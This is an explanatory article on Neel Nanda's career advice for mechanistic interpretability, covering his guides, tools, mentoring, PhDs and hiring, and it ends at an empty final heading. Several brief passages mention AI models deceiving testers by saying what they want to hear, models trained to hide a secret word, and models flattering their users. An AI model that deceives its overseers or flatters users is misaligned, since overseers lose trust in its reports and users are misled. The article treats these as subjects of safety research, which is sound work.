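# Neel Nanda's 80,000 Hours podcast advice on careers in mechanistic interpretability

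## The first guides and interviews, 2022 to 2023

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies what happens inside AI models. In July 2025 Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good with their work. The show published the interview in two parts. Part 1, from 8 September 2025, covers what the field has achieved and where Nanda's expectations have changed. Part 2, 80,000 Hours' *Neel Nanda on leading a Google DeepMind team at 26* (2025), followed on 15 September and covers careers. By then, Wiblin writes, Nanda had mentored about 50 junior researchers. Nanda's 2023 podcast interviews were on other shows, and he first wrote down his career advice in blog posts in late 2022.

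### What mechanistic interpretability studies

A neural network consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and simple arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. A large language model has billions of parameters, and engineers don't choose their values. Instead, they run the network on an example, and an algorithm nudges the parameters so that the output would have been slightly better. People in the field therefore say that networks are grown, not designed. In part 1 of the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda puts the number of nudges in the trillions and compares the process with evolution, which produces working organisms without a blueprint.

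While a network processes an input, it computes further lists of numbers at each layer, called activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can read every parameter and activation, but the numbers are unlabeled. Mechanistic interpretability is research that uses these numbers, as well as the inputs and outputs, to understand what the network does.

One of the simplest tools in mechanistic interpretability is the probe, a classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a concept. To build a probe for harmful requests, a researcher records the activations on many harmful and harmless prompts and fits a simple statistical model to separate the two. A probe detects only the concept it was built for, while a sparse autoencoder works without a concept chosen in advance. It splits activations into many components, few of them active at once, in the hope that each will have a meaning people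 can understand. Nanda's first guides hardly needed either tool, and sparse autoencoders became popular only after those guides came out.

### A network that adds by rotating

In interviews, Nanda repeatedly brings up an early success with clock arithmetic. Addition modulo 113 works like addition on a clock with 113 hours: 100 plus 50 goes once past the top and lands on 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network behind modern language models, on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon memorised those sums but failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the same data, it learned to answer nearly all the unseen sums correctly, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

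The trained network represents numbers as angles. For a frequency k, it represents the number a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, and does the same with b. It then uses trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y to get the sine and cosine of the combined angle. For each candidate answer c, the network computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum exactly when c is the right answer. The wrap-around at 113 needs no extra step, because a full turn brings an angle back to where it started. A single wave is almost as high at some wrong answers, so the network adds waves of five frequencies, which reinforce one another at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

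As evidence for this account, Nanda and colleagues found periodic patterns throughout the weights and activations, and a formula built from the five frequencies explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs. In the most persuasive test, performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies and improved slightly when they removed the other 95 per cent of frequencies. Those results would be unlikely if the account merely happened to fit the outputs. The account also explained the jump. The rotation method had been growing gradually, but the network's answers to new sums improved only once training had removed the memorised answers.

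Many machine-learning researchers regarded networks as inscrutable, but Nanda had worked out one network's algorithm from its internals without knowing it in advance. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a podcast interview from September 2023, he called the result a proof of concept for the ambitious version of the field. That ambition was widely shared. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a literature review, defines the field by the aim of specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode. Nanda had given up on that aim by 2025.

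Nanda was open about the limits of this result, which came from a toy model. He pointed out on The Inside View that the network had memorised the values of its waves at 113 points rather than learning trigonometry in general. Later work suggested that an explanation of one network may not carry over to another, even in arithmetic. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a project that Nanda mentored, extended the analysis to other mathematical operations and found that networks that differed only in their random starting point learned different combinations of representations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues for a common algorithm at a more abstract level, but it also reports earlier findings that a change in training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism for the same sums.

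### From a mathematics degree to DeepMind

Nanda did this work as an independent researcher, and the advice draws heavily on his own path into the field. He finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020 and nearly went into finance. Instead he spent a year on three internships: mathematical theory at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, fairness and robustness at DeepMind, and interpretability at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He said on The Inside View that none of them quite felt right. He then joined the AI company Anthropic to work under Chris Olah, who had founded this line of research, and later left to work alone. He joined DeepMind in early 2023 without a PhD.

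Nanda said he decided to stay in the field only after the modular-addition result, which came from the first project he felt he had led himself. He argued from this experience that enjoying a subject and being good at it multiply a person's output so much that he would not switch even if another safety topic proved twice as important. The point is sensible, though he made it after his own choice had worked out well.

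### TransformerLens and short feedback loops

When Nanda left Anthropic, he also lost access to its internal software. He found the open-source alternatives so frustrating that he wrote his own, TransformerLens, and opened its repository in August 2022. According to the project's readme, the main inspiration for its interface was Garcon, a tool that Nelson Elhage and Olah had built inside Anthropic.

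TransformerLens loads an already trained language model, stores any activation the user asks for, and lets the user edit, remove or replace activations while the model runs. Suppose a researcher suspects that one component of a model copies names from earlier in a text. They can run a sentence through the model, look at what the component did, switch it off, and see whether the model still predicts the name. The documentation, *Transformer Lens*, describes the design principle as keeping the gap between having an idea and seeing the result as small as possible.

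Nanda uses "feedback loop" mostly to mean the time between making a choice in research and learning whether it was a good one. In ordinary machine learning, a researcher often has to train a model to test an idea, which can take hours or days. Someone who studies a small model that is already trained can have an answer within minutes, and so can test many more guesses in a week. This matters a great deal for beginners, because most of their guesses are wrong. People other than Nanda now maintain TransformerLens, which loads more than 9,000 open models.

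### "Concrete Steps" and the 200 problems

The main guide of this period is "Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability". Nanda dates it to 25 December 2022 in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, the index of posts on his website. The text mentions LLaMA 7B, which Meta released in February 2023, so he edited the guide after first publishing it. In September 2025 he published a new guide, which divides the path into the field into three stages.

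"Concrete Steps" tells newcomers to spend at least a third of their time writing code and experimenting on models, and not only reading. It keeps the preparation short and attaches a test to each part:

- train a simple network to recognise handwritten digits;
- write a working copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, without pasting code;
- work through Callum McDougall's interpretability tutorials and understand 80 per cent of the solutions;
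- optionally, read Nanda's glossary of the field and follow the gist of most of it.

When a reader asked how long this would take, Nanda gave guesses that added up to between 35 and 100 hours and called them extremely uncertain. He thought people tended to prepare too much. In a companion guide to the prerequisites, he and Smith wrote that most people "wildly overestimate" the skills they need.

The guide then offers three routes. The default is to study one paper in depth. The reader loads the model used in the paper, checks the main claims in code, notes which ones look suspicious, and tries to replicate most of the work. Any remaining question can become original research, and an easy first one is whether the findings hold in a different model. The second route is to pick an open problem. Nanda suggests choosing five, spending a day or two on each as in a weekend hackathon, and continuing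 with the favourite. The third is to read around the field, again with code open. Nanda advises anyone who feels stuck after several weeks on one route to try another for a few days.

Nanda recommends small models throughout. Models up to the size of GPT-2 Medium, with a few hundred million parameters, ran in a free online notebook, and he considered anything much above six or seven billion parameters not worth the trouble. There was evidence that studying small models could help explain large ones. At Anthropic, Nanda and others had found "induction heads" in two-layer models. These are components that detect an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it then, so that "Neel" leads to "Nanda" in a text that has already used the full name. The team later found them in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and Nanda afterward saw them in one with 70 billion. One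 example does not show that most findings transfer, but it gave even people who could afford more computing a reason to study small models.

In the guide, Nanda warns most strongly against self-deception. In his experience, the most common mistake among junior researchers was to invent an elaborate explanation and miss a simple one. A model that seems to reason about a sentence may only be copying a word or completing a common word pair. He advises researchers to look for evidence against their hypothesis by first ruling out simple mechanisms, then making many small changes to the prompt to see which of them break the behaviour. Rough methods are fine for generating ideas, as long as researchers don't rely on them for their conclusions.

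Nanda's series "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", begun in December 2022, gave newcomers problems to work on. It covers nine areas, from toy language models to game-playing agents, and grades problems by difficulty. An A problem should take a newcomer with some preparation a few days to two weeks, a B problem several weeks or more, and a C problem could fill an internship of two or three months. D problems are ambitious ideas that still need planning. One problem is to find out whether a small network that adds five-digit numbers uses anything like the rotation method. In a talk based on the series, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda recommended arithmetic-like tasks like this to people who had never done such research. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, written for a hackathon in January 2023, Nanda shortened the approach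 to fit a weekend: copy a demonstration notebook, choose an A problem, and look things up when stuck.

How much research came from the list is unclear. Jay Bailey turned it into a *Spreadsheet for 200 concrete problems in interpretability* so that people could sort the problems and find collaborators. According to a prediction-market page, *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), only 12 problems had work listed by 20 July 2023. That probably understates the activity, since people had to report their own work. Nanda had said from the start that a failed project was a win if it taught its author something. In July 2024 he added a note that he no longer recommended the series as a reliable source of problems.

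Nanda based the guides on his own experience and that of the people he mentored. He had newcomers in MATS, a full-time programme that pairs them with established researchers, spend much of their first month on "Concrete Steps". He didn't compare them with people who had learned some other way. He also apologised that most of the links led to his own work, which was partly due to the state of the field. According to the 2024 review, the field's most accessible introductions were scattered across blogs and lists, including Nanda's.

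### What Nanda told listeners in 2023

AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk research, released its interview with Nanda in February 2023. Most of it is about papers, and the career advice comes near the end. Nanda described the work as part mathematics, part natural science and part programming, with experiments that run fast. He thought it worth trying because some people who would do badly elsewhere in AI safety might do well in it, and vice versa. He pointed listeners to TransformerLens, "Concrete Steps" and the 200 problems.

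In the Inside View interview, Nanda gave more detail on how to do the research. He described three ways of working: confirming a hypothesis, trying to break it, and exploring without a clear hypothesis by plotting things and following up whatever looks odd. Exploring had produced his biggest insights. He still wanted researchers to start with two or more guesses, because it is hard to notice a surprise without expecting something. His example was a network trained on the board game Othello. Other researchers had failed to read the board from its activations using simple probes to detect black and white pieces. Nanda found that simple probes worked when used to detect the current player's pieces and the opponent's, a more useful distinction for a network that plays both sides. He also recommended his recordings of himself doing research, since published papers leave out the decisions a beginner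 has to learn to make.

Nanda hoped the field would eventually let people audit an AI system for deception. An honest model and a capable one that has learned to say what its testers want to hear could behave identically in tests, and then only their internals would distinguish them. On AXRP he said that an audit that took a team two years would be reasonably useful, and one that took a day much more so. As a step towards this, he wanted at least 20 well-understood mechanisms in real language models, and he counted three at the time. On The Inside View he guessed that researchers could in theory answer most reasonable questions about why GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did what it did.

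He attached large caveats to all of this. He told Filan that the known successes might be cherry-picked easy cases and that the field might be "completely doomed", and he asked listeners of The Inside View not to count on it. He also distinguished his own ambitious work from simpler methods, such as using a probe to detect when a model is lying. He thought these methods were worth trying because they were easy and it would be embarrassing to have missed them if they worked, but that they did not explain how a model reached its answer. Two years later he told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

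## How to enter the field: the 2025 interview and guide

### Whether to join at all

By July 2025 Nanda thought that mechanistic interpretability drew too many people relative to the rest of AI safety, but he still wanted more good researchers in it. In part 1 of the 80,000 Hours interview, he said he wasn't sure that joining had become much less valuable than a few years before. He considered a complete understanding of networks less likely than before, and modest, useful results more likely.

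The case against joining is about neglectedness, the idea that one more person achieves more where few others are working. Nanda expects mechanistic interpretability to be oversubscribed because its puzzles are absorbing and it has better teaching materials than newer areas such as AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. He also worried that too few people were excited about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

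Nanda bases his case for joining the field on personal fit. He thinks people in AI safety get too caught up in neglectedness and treat researchers as more interchangeable than they are. He still believes he would be much less effective in another area, even leaving aside what he has learned, because fast experiments motivate him. But he advises anyone indifferent between areas to pick a more neglected one.

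Wiblin doubted that fit could differ so much between areas for someone aged 19 or 20. He could see why an economist might suit microeconomics and not macroeconomics, but not why a newcomer would suit interpretability and not scalable oversight. Nanda admitted that he had no trial data, but replied that the best junior researchers are far better than the merely decent ones, and that it is unclear how well their ability transfers between areas. He said that some people are driven and flexible enough to succeed almost anywhere. Others are outstanding experimental scientists, and some depend on quick results to stay motivated.

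Nanda's reply only partly answers Wiblin. A wide gap between the best and the rest within interpretability doesn't show that the best would do worse elsewhere, and by Nanda's account flexible people and strong experimentalists would also do well in control. But his practical advice is sound either way. Since people judge their own fit badly, he wants them to try several areas and apply widely, even if they put most of their effort into the neglected ones. He would be sad to see someone apply only to control and narrowly miss the bar when they would have been solid in interpretability.

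Nanda leads a team that hires in this field, and he acknowledged that listeners might suspect him of recruiting. He said he sometimes steers people elsewhere, and mentioned Cody Rushing, a researcher he had mentored who now works on control at Redwood Research. When a reader of his 2025 guide asked how long to spend choosing an area, Nanda replied that a weekend on a small project would probably reveal more about their fit than a lot of reading.

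### First steps

Nanda most often sees people with an academic background make the mistake of feeling they must read 20 papers before doing anything. He told Wiblin that the field is experimental and "very shallow", so a newcomer needs only a few concepts to follow current papers. He recommends starting with ARENA, a free set of coding tutorials that includes McDougall's interpretability exercises. The next step, as in his first guide, is to replicate a paper and extend it. He counts a project dropped after two weeks as a success if the beginner learned from it.

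Nanda had met people who thought they needed a mathematics degree before entering the field. In his view the important subject is linear algebra, and researchers need to understand what a matrix equation means rather than memorize theorems. He also listed the basics of probability, information theory and vector calculus, and said he had hardly ever used any other mathematics in his research. Wiblin wondered whether this was easy to say for someone who had done so well in mathematics competitions. Nanda conceded that it helps to be smart and to reason fluently about abstract ideas. He had sharpened that skill through mathematics, but he knew people who had learned it in very different subjects.

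### The three stages

In the interview Nanda gave this advice in a few minutes. His guide, published that September, turns it into a timetable.

The first stage covers the basics and takes at most one month full-time, or about 200 hours. It assumes some Python and introductory machine learning. The learner writes a small transformer from scratch and works through selected ARENA exercises. They also learn four techniques well enough to apply them to GPT-2 Small: training probes, using (but not training) sparse autoencoders, finding the texts that most strongly activate a component, and activation patching.

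Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another. In the highlights that Wiblin published with part 1, Nanda explains it with two questions, which sport Michael Jordan plays and which sport Babe Ruth plays. The researcher copies the activations of one part of the network from the Jordan run into the Ruth run. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part carries information about the sport.

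Nanda tells learners to skim most papers, study at least one closely, and move on after a month even if they don't feel finished. A month looks like more than enough time for the tutorials alone. ARENA also runs as a full-time taught course, and its January 2026 edition spent one week on transformers and mechanistic interpretability (*ARENA 7.0 Impact Report*, 2026).

In the second stage, the learner spends two to four weeks on mini-projects, which are throwaway pieces of research that take one to five days each. One suggested project is to take the finding that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request, and check it in another model. Another is to use as many methods as possible to uncover a secret word that researchers trained models to hide. As rough limits, Nanda suggests that learners try another approach after two hours without learning anything,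 and says they can choose another problem after two or three dead ends. He also warns against switching so often that they never learn how to get unstuck. After each project, the learner spends at least an hour reviewing what went wrong and what to do differently.

*New ARENA material*, a February 2026 post, announced eight more exercise sets of one or two days each. They include guided replications of two papers that Nanda had suggested for mini-projects, one on probes for true and false statements and one on how models reason step by step. A learner who wants to practice working without instructions now has to go beyond those replications.

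In the third stage the learner works in sprints of one to two weeks and begins to write up results. After each sprint the learner changes projects by default, and continues only if the work is going very well. Longer projects therefore grow out of successful sprints, which keeps beginners from committing months to their first ambitious idea. The approach also favours questions that yield something within two weeks, so a beginner may abandon a good project that starts slowly.

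Much of this advice was already in "Concrete Steps", which recommended short preparation, early coding, replicating and extending a paper, and distrusting one's own explanations. But the earlier guide suggested a series of very short projects only as a way to choose among open problems, while the 2025 guide makes them a separate stage. The new guide also raises the preparation time from a guess of 35 to 100 hours to a maximum of 200, and adds probes and sparse autoencoders to the basics. Nanda no longer recommends research on small networks trained to do arithmetic, which was the subject of his own first success and which he once suggested to people new to research.

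### Learning the fast skills first

Nanda orders the stages by feedback loop. People learn by making choices and seeing how they turn out, so they improve fastest at skills where the result comes quickly. The guide sorts research skills accordingly:

| Time until feedback | Examples |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | writing and debugging experiments, interpreting a single result |
| Days | understanding the field's concepts, exploring without getting stuck |
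| Weeks | choosing the next experiment, deciding when to drop a project |
| Months | coming up with good research ideas |

If each experiment takes half an hour, a beginner could see the results of up to 400 experiments in a working month of 200 hours. In the same month, they would decide perhaps four times, once a week, whether to continue a project, and they would learn nothing about an idea that takes three months to test. Mini-projects concentrate on the first two rows of the table, and sprints add the third.

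The last row is the core of "research taste", the intuitions that guide which problems, directions and experiments researchers choose. Nanda divides it into three parts: a gut feeling that something is promising or dubious, a deep understanding of the subject, and a view of which questions matter to the field. He tells beginners to set taste aside at first, partly because it takes so long to develop and partly because they can rely on other people's. They can get a reasonable problem by extending a published paper or taking an idea from a mentor, before they can come up with one themselves.

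Beginners also tend to develop strong convictions about research directions before they learn to doubt the bad ones. Experienced researchers with good taste often have strong convictions too, so a novice can mistake confidence for taste. Nanda thinks it can be useful to pursue such a conviction once or twice and find out that it was wrong, ideally in a project that lasts days. For later practice, he suggests reading only a paper's introduction, predicting its methods and main results, and then checking, which gives some feedback on research judgement within an hour.

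The argument is plausible, but Nanda offers no comparison with people who learned in a different order. Fast feedback can also mislead, since a program that runs and draws a clean graph is immediately encouraging, while a misreading of the graph may go unnoticed for weeks. Nanda lists spotting such illusions as a slow skill, and he asks beginners to spend five minutes listing ways a hypothesis could be false before each test of it.

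### A worked exercise: making a model happier

One exercise in the first stage is to build a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. The learner asks a language model to write 32 happy and 32 sad prompts, runs them through GPT-2 Small, and records the residual stream at a middle layer. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer takes as input and adds to. The steering vector is the average of these activations over the happy prompts minus their average over the sad ones.

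In GPT-2 Small these lists have 768 numbers. With three numbers, and invented values, the calculation looks like this:

- average over happy prompts: (2.0, 0.5, −1.0)
- average over sad prompts: (0.5, 0.5, 1.0)
- steering vector: (1.5, 0, −2.0)

The second number is the same in both averages, so it cancels. Whatever the two sets of prompts share, such as being short English sentences, should largely cancel in the same way, leaving the differences between them.

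The learner then gives the model a neutral prompt and adds a multiple of the vector at the same layer as the model generates text. If an activation is (0.2, 1.1, 0.4) and the multiple is 2, it becomes (3.2, 1.1, −3.6), and later layers use the altered numbers. Another language model then rates how happy the texts sound. The average rating out of 10 might be 4.0 without steering, 5.5 with a multiple of 1 and 7.5 with a multiple of 2, while a multiple of 10 produces gibberish.

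Nanda advises learners to try many values for the multiple, because it matters a great deal. He also advises them to leave out the first token (the first word or word fragment) of each prompt when averaging, because its activations are often unusually large and would distort the result.

A higher rating shows that the intervention changed the text, but not that the vector represents happiness. If most of the happy prompts ended in exclamation marks, the vector would partly encode punctuation. Adding a random vector of the same length is a useful check. Nanda cites a method for removing knowledge from models. Its inventors attributed its effect to a meaningful steering vector, but later work found that a large random vector did just as well. In one of the newer exercises in *New ARENA material*, the learner has to explain why a steering experiment fails.

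### TransformerLens and nnsight

For experiments like this one, Nanda tells learners to master at least one software library. In September 2025 he recommended TransformerLens for models of up to nine billion parameters, especially for complicated experiments or comparing many models. For larger models he recommended nnsight, which is faster and works directly on the standard versions of models on the platform Hugging Face. He added that a third version of TransformerLens, then in testing, worked well with large models.

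That version came out in April 2026. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that it was needed because the library reimplemented every type of model in its own code, so support for new models lagged and any difference from the original could introduce errors. The library now wraps the original Hugging Face model, as nnsight does, and covers 48 model architectures, while version 2.0 began with roughly two dozen model families. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* warns that the next major version will remove the old way of loading models.

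Older tutorials still run for now, but a learner who adapts them to the new loader may get different internal values. The old loader rescaled and centred a model's parameters by default, while the new one leaves them as published unless the user turns on a compatibility mode.

The choice between the two libraries therefore depends less on model size than it did in 2025, though nnsight keeps an advantage for very large models. nnsight, which had a new release in November 2026, lets users write an experiment on a laptop and run it on a model hosted by a research service. At its launch, TransformerLens 3.0 had no settled way to split a model across several GPUs.

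Researchers who need speed can also use vLLM-Lens, which is based on vLLM, software for running models quickly, though a beginner working on GPT-2 Small has little to gain from it. *vLLM-Lens* (2026) reports that the tool recorded activations from a 30-billion-parameter model 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens and 10.6 times as fast as the then-current version of nnsight for vLLM. Its developers ran this test on the computers for which they had optimised the tool, and in a provisional test on a single processor, an unreleased version of nnsight matched its speed. The tool reads and edits only the residual stream, and its developers recommend TransformerLens and nnsight for other kinds of experiment.

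### Language models as tutors

The largest addition since the first guides is advice on learning with language models. In part 2 of the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda said that anyone entering a field without using them was making a mistake. He reasoned in mid-2025 that the models fell short of experts but did well at the level of a junior researcher, which is what a newcomer needs. Models have improved a great deal since then, and in the guide he expected this part of his advice to become outdated quickly.

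Nanda thinks most people use language models too passively. When they ask for a summary of a paper, they can't easily tell whether they have understood it. He recommends giving the model the paper, explaining it back in one's own words, and asking what the explanation got wrong or left out. The model can also set exercises and mark the answers.

This works only if the model criticises freely, and models tend to flatter their users. Nanda suggests telling the model that a friend wrote the text and will be upset by anything less than brutal honesty, so that criticism becomes the way to please. For factual questions, he suggests giving one model's answer to a model from another company and asking it to find the flaws. He accepts that the second model may invent some, because he prefers too many objections to too few.

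Nanda says that someone who only needs a program to work can leave the code to an AI agent, but someone doing ARENA to learn should write it themselves and use the model only as a tutor. ARENA used to discourage AI assistance with its exercises. However, the later post *New ARENA material* leans towards having more people use language models to get through the exercises faster and complete by hand only those that seem worthwhile.

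Experiments on learning give some support to Nanda's stricter rule. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 programming students who used ChatGPT with 26 who worked without AI. On one task, the unaided students took an average of 11.4 minutes and the ChatGPT users took 5.9. Immediately afterwards, 85 per cent of the unaided students could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48 per cent of the ChatGPT users. At a later test, 41 per cent of the ChatGPT users could not recall any line, compared with 4 per cent of the unaided students.

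A trial closer to a newcomer's situation had professional software engineers learn an unfamiliar library. According to the review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin found that those with AI help scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz and were not significantly faster. But AI help can also improve learning. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, described in the same review, access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. It was mainly participants who had asked for explanations who gained, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Participants in both trials chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated to begin with.

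None of these experiments involved interpretability, and all of them measured what people could do or remember without help. Unaided performance matters less to a researcher who will always have an AI system to write code, but that researcher still has to notice when a result is wrong. Nanda recommends that, before writing up a project, researchers reimplement by hand any key experiment that a model mostly coded.

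## Mentors, PhDs and jobs: the advice and its results

### Ninety minutes a week

Mini-projects teach a beginner to run experiments, but they give little practice in judging whether a project is worth another month. In part 2 of the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda suggests relying on a mentor's judgement for this. He does most of his own mentoring through MATS. About every six months he takes on eight scholars, puts them in pairs with one project per pair, and meets each pair for 90 minutes a week. He said he could fit eight people into one evening, but had about 16 at the time because he was bad at getting earlier scholars to move on.

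MATS scholars work at least 40 hours a week, so each pair puts in about 80 hours for every 90 minutes of Nanda's time. He thinks this works because research skills differ in how much time they take to use. Writing and debugging code fills most of the week, and he often doesn't read his scholars' code. Research taste is slow to develop but takes only minutes to apply. If a pair plans to spend three weeks on an experiment that can't tell their two hypotheses apart, a mentor who notices this in ten minutes saves them 240 hours.

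The arrangement requires scholars who can work without much help, and Nanda selects for them. The scholars also have to find their own bugs, which can produce convincing but wrong results.

*MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, by a fellow who worked under other mentors in early 2026, describes a similar routine. The fellow and a teammate presented their experiments for just under an hour every Thursday, and often found that a full day's work had been bound to fail. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, so Nanda's 90 minutes is not unusually short.

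### An application that is itself research

Nanda chooses scholars by having applicants do a small research project. For the round that began in autumn 2025, he asked them to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, plus up to two hours for a summary. He wanted to see a hypothesis, evidence for and against it, and a clear write-up that taught him something new. Applicants could use language models for code and prose, because he wanted to know how well they would work with the tools available to them in practice. MATS's general application forbids such help unless a particular test allows it.

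About 32 applicants went on to a paid five-week online phase, with three part-time weeks of preparation and a two-week sprint in pairs. Nanda then chose about eight for the 12-week research phase, mainly based on their sprints. This process resembles the later stages of his written guide, a mini-project followed by a sprint. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced the same two phases and similar numbers for the next round. Applications were due on 23 December 2025, the online phase ran in February and March, and the research phase ran from June to August.

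This lets people without credentials show what they can do. Five of the eight scholars in an earlier 2025 cohort had little prior experience with interpretability. It takes a lot of unpaid work, but so does the usual route. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an applicant reports spending 22 hours on MATS's general process without getting an offer, whereas someone Nanda rejects at least has a finished project.

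Nanda calls his own selection very noisy, and so is selection across MATS as a whole. MATS (2026) analysed its admissions and found that what it knew about applicants explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. The analysis covers only people who got in, and the relationship would probably be stronger across all applicants. Still, someone who narrowly misses a place has good reason to try again, and MATS reports that it routinely accepts people who have applied many times.

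### Finding a mentor by email

Most people who want a mentor won't get one of Nanda's eight places, and many will have to email a stranger. He tells them to assume the reader is busy and may stop at any point, so they should put the key facts and the request first, and can put any detail in a linked document. He answers many emails that take him less than a minute, but few that take longer.

Nanda also wants people to say what is impressive about them, and suggests presenting it as information to help the reader prioritise. He is more interested in a specific contribution to a paper or software library than in membership of a well-known lab. A good question can also show competence. For example, an email might begin: "I repeated your main experiment on a second model and the effect disappeared. Did you ever see that?" The reader can answer this in a sentence.

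Nanda thinks the most common mistake people make is writing to the most prominent person in an area. The first author of a paper, who usually did most of the work, is more likely to reply than the senior academic named last. Someone who joined a team in the past six months may have time to mentor a newcomer when the team's leader has none. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* similarly advises applicants not to choose only projects with famous mentors.

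Nanda is well placed to give this advice because he receives these emails, and Wiblin agreed with almost all of it. But neither had counted replies, and another researcher might dislike a list of achievements at the top of an email.

### Whether to do a PhD

Nanda joked that the most important reason for his early success was that he hadn't wasted five years on a PhD. But when Wiblin asked whether this was the wrong time to start one, Nanda said it was complicated.

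Nanda thinks many people wrongly assume that they have to finish a PhD. He sees a PhD as an environment for learning to do research, and thinks a student who is offered a research job that looks better should take it. A year's leave of absence is often easy to arrange and lets the student return. His example is Josh Engels, whom he persuaded to leave an interpretability PhD a few years early and join his team. He admitted to being very biased about this, since he was hiring. Engels had also already done excellent work, so his case is a poor guide for a student without an offer.

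The main argument for a PhD is freedom, since supervisors often let students work on whatever they like and managers in companies are less willing to. Nanda thinks the field still needs people who can start new research agendas, and some researchers he respects recommend a PhD because being left alone for a while is one of the best ways to learn how. Some people, though, are miserable with so little support. A newcomer at a company gets more resources and learns more engineering.

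Nanda thinks the choice of supervisor matters most, because teams differ from one another more than academia differs from industry. He says that supervising well is a separate skill from doing good research, and that the most famous supervisors are often the worst because they have no time. He advises applicants to talk candidly with a supervisor's current students and ask how much time the supervisor gives them, what they get out of it and what they would change. He calls it "a trap" when a supervisor has a great reputation but the students complain.

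Talking to a potential supervisor's students is some of Nanda's best advice, because a few conversations can prevent years of bad supervision. Current students depend on their supervisor and may hold back criticism, so former students are worth asking too.

### Getting hired

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that AI companies look mainly for research ability and engineering skill. He calls a paper a "portable credential", because good work counts whether its author was at a prestigious university or working alone. But employers use shortcuts, and are more likely to read a paper from a well-known lab. He therefore recommends that job seekers tell a company's researchers about their work, at conferences or when they apply.

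The chance to write such a paper is less evenly spread. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* is by a fellow who had expected to pay for experiments from a salary, but came to think this largely impossible for serious work. MATS budgeted $1,000 a week per fellow for computing, and the fellow and a teammate asked for $3,000 more. They also avoided two dead ends because other fellows happened to know that someone was already pursuing the same ideas. A researcher working alone can still study small models cheaply, but may not learn in time that someone else is already working on an idea.

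Nanda uses "engineering skill" to mean the ability to work in a codebase that hundreds of people have written and nobody can keep in their head, not the ability to solve the short puzzles common in coding interviews. An engineer has to know when to trace a fault to its source and when to trust someone else's code without reading it. This is hard to learn outside a technology company, though an outstanding researcher can do without it. In mid-2025 he expected it to remain useful for longer than simpler coding skills, which AI agents were quickly taking over.

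MATS's experience gives some reason to distrust coding tests. MATS analysed applicants' scores on CodeSignal, an online test. A randomly chosen admitted applicant outscored a randomly chosen rejected one roughly 70 to 78 per cent of the time. But the scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings of the fellows' work, perhaps partly because few low scorers got in. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, written by someone who got full marks, reports that the test mostly requires applicants to restructure and extend existing code, unlike a classic puzzle.

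Nanda thinks people who join an AI company to make it safer need a plan. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR, had told Wiblin that technical people often hope to influence a company's decisions but lack the time and political skill. Nanda partly agreed. He said that a few senior people at DeepMind, such as his manager Rohin Shah, deal with the rest of the company, and most safety researchers support them with evidence and working code.

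Nanda would encourage people to join companies that care less about safety only if they are good at navigating organisations and finding opportunities, comfortable with colleagues they disagree with, and able to keep their own views when surrounded by different ones. He finds the last of these hard, and he advises against joining for anyone who isn't better at it than he is.

### Luck surface area

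Asked how he had done so much by 26, Nanda said it was mostly luck. He joined a tiny field just before it grew, and was soon one of its most experienced people. He thinks people can still increase their "luck surface area", the number of ways good opportunities can reach them, by getting to know others, publishing things, and saying yes often enough that people keep bringing them ideas.

In one of his own examples, Nanda wrote a blog post every day for a month to get over his perfectionism, which is how he met his partner. In another, he recorded himself reading a well-known interpretability paper for three hours and posted the video unedited. It got about 30,000 views. He also joined DeepMind as an individual researcher and took over the team when its lead stepped down a few months later, without knowing whether he would be good at it.

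Nanda sums this up as "you can just do things", provided the downside is low. If he had led the team badly, he would have stepped down and someone else would have taken over. He had reasoned the same way when he chose a year of internships over an offer from the trading firm Jane Street, since he could leave AI safety if it was terrible. The same year would be much riskier for someone with no savings and no such offer.

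All these examples turned out well, but podcasts seldom interview people who blogged for a month and got nothing from it. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* describes getting to know the other fellows as very useful, and events outside the programme as fun but leading to nothing significant. It advises fellows who go to events to help their careers to spend more of that time on their projects.

### What became of the people he mentored

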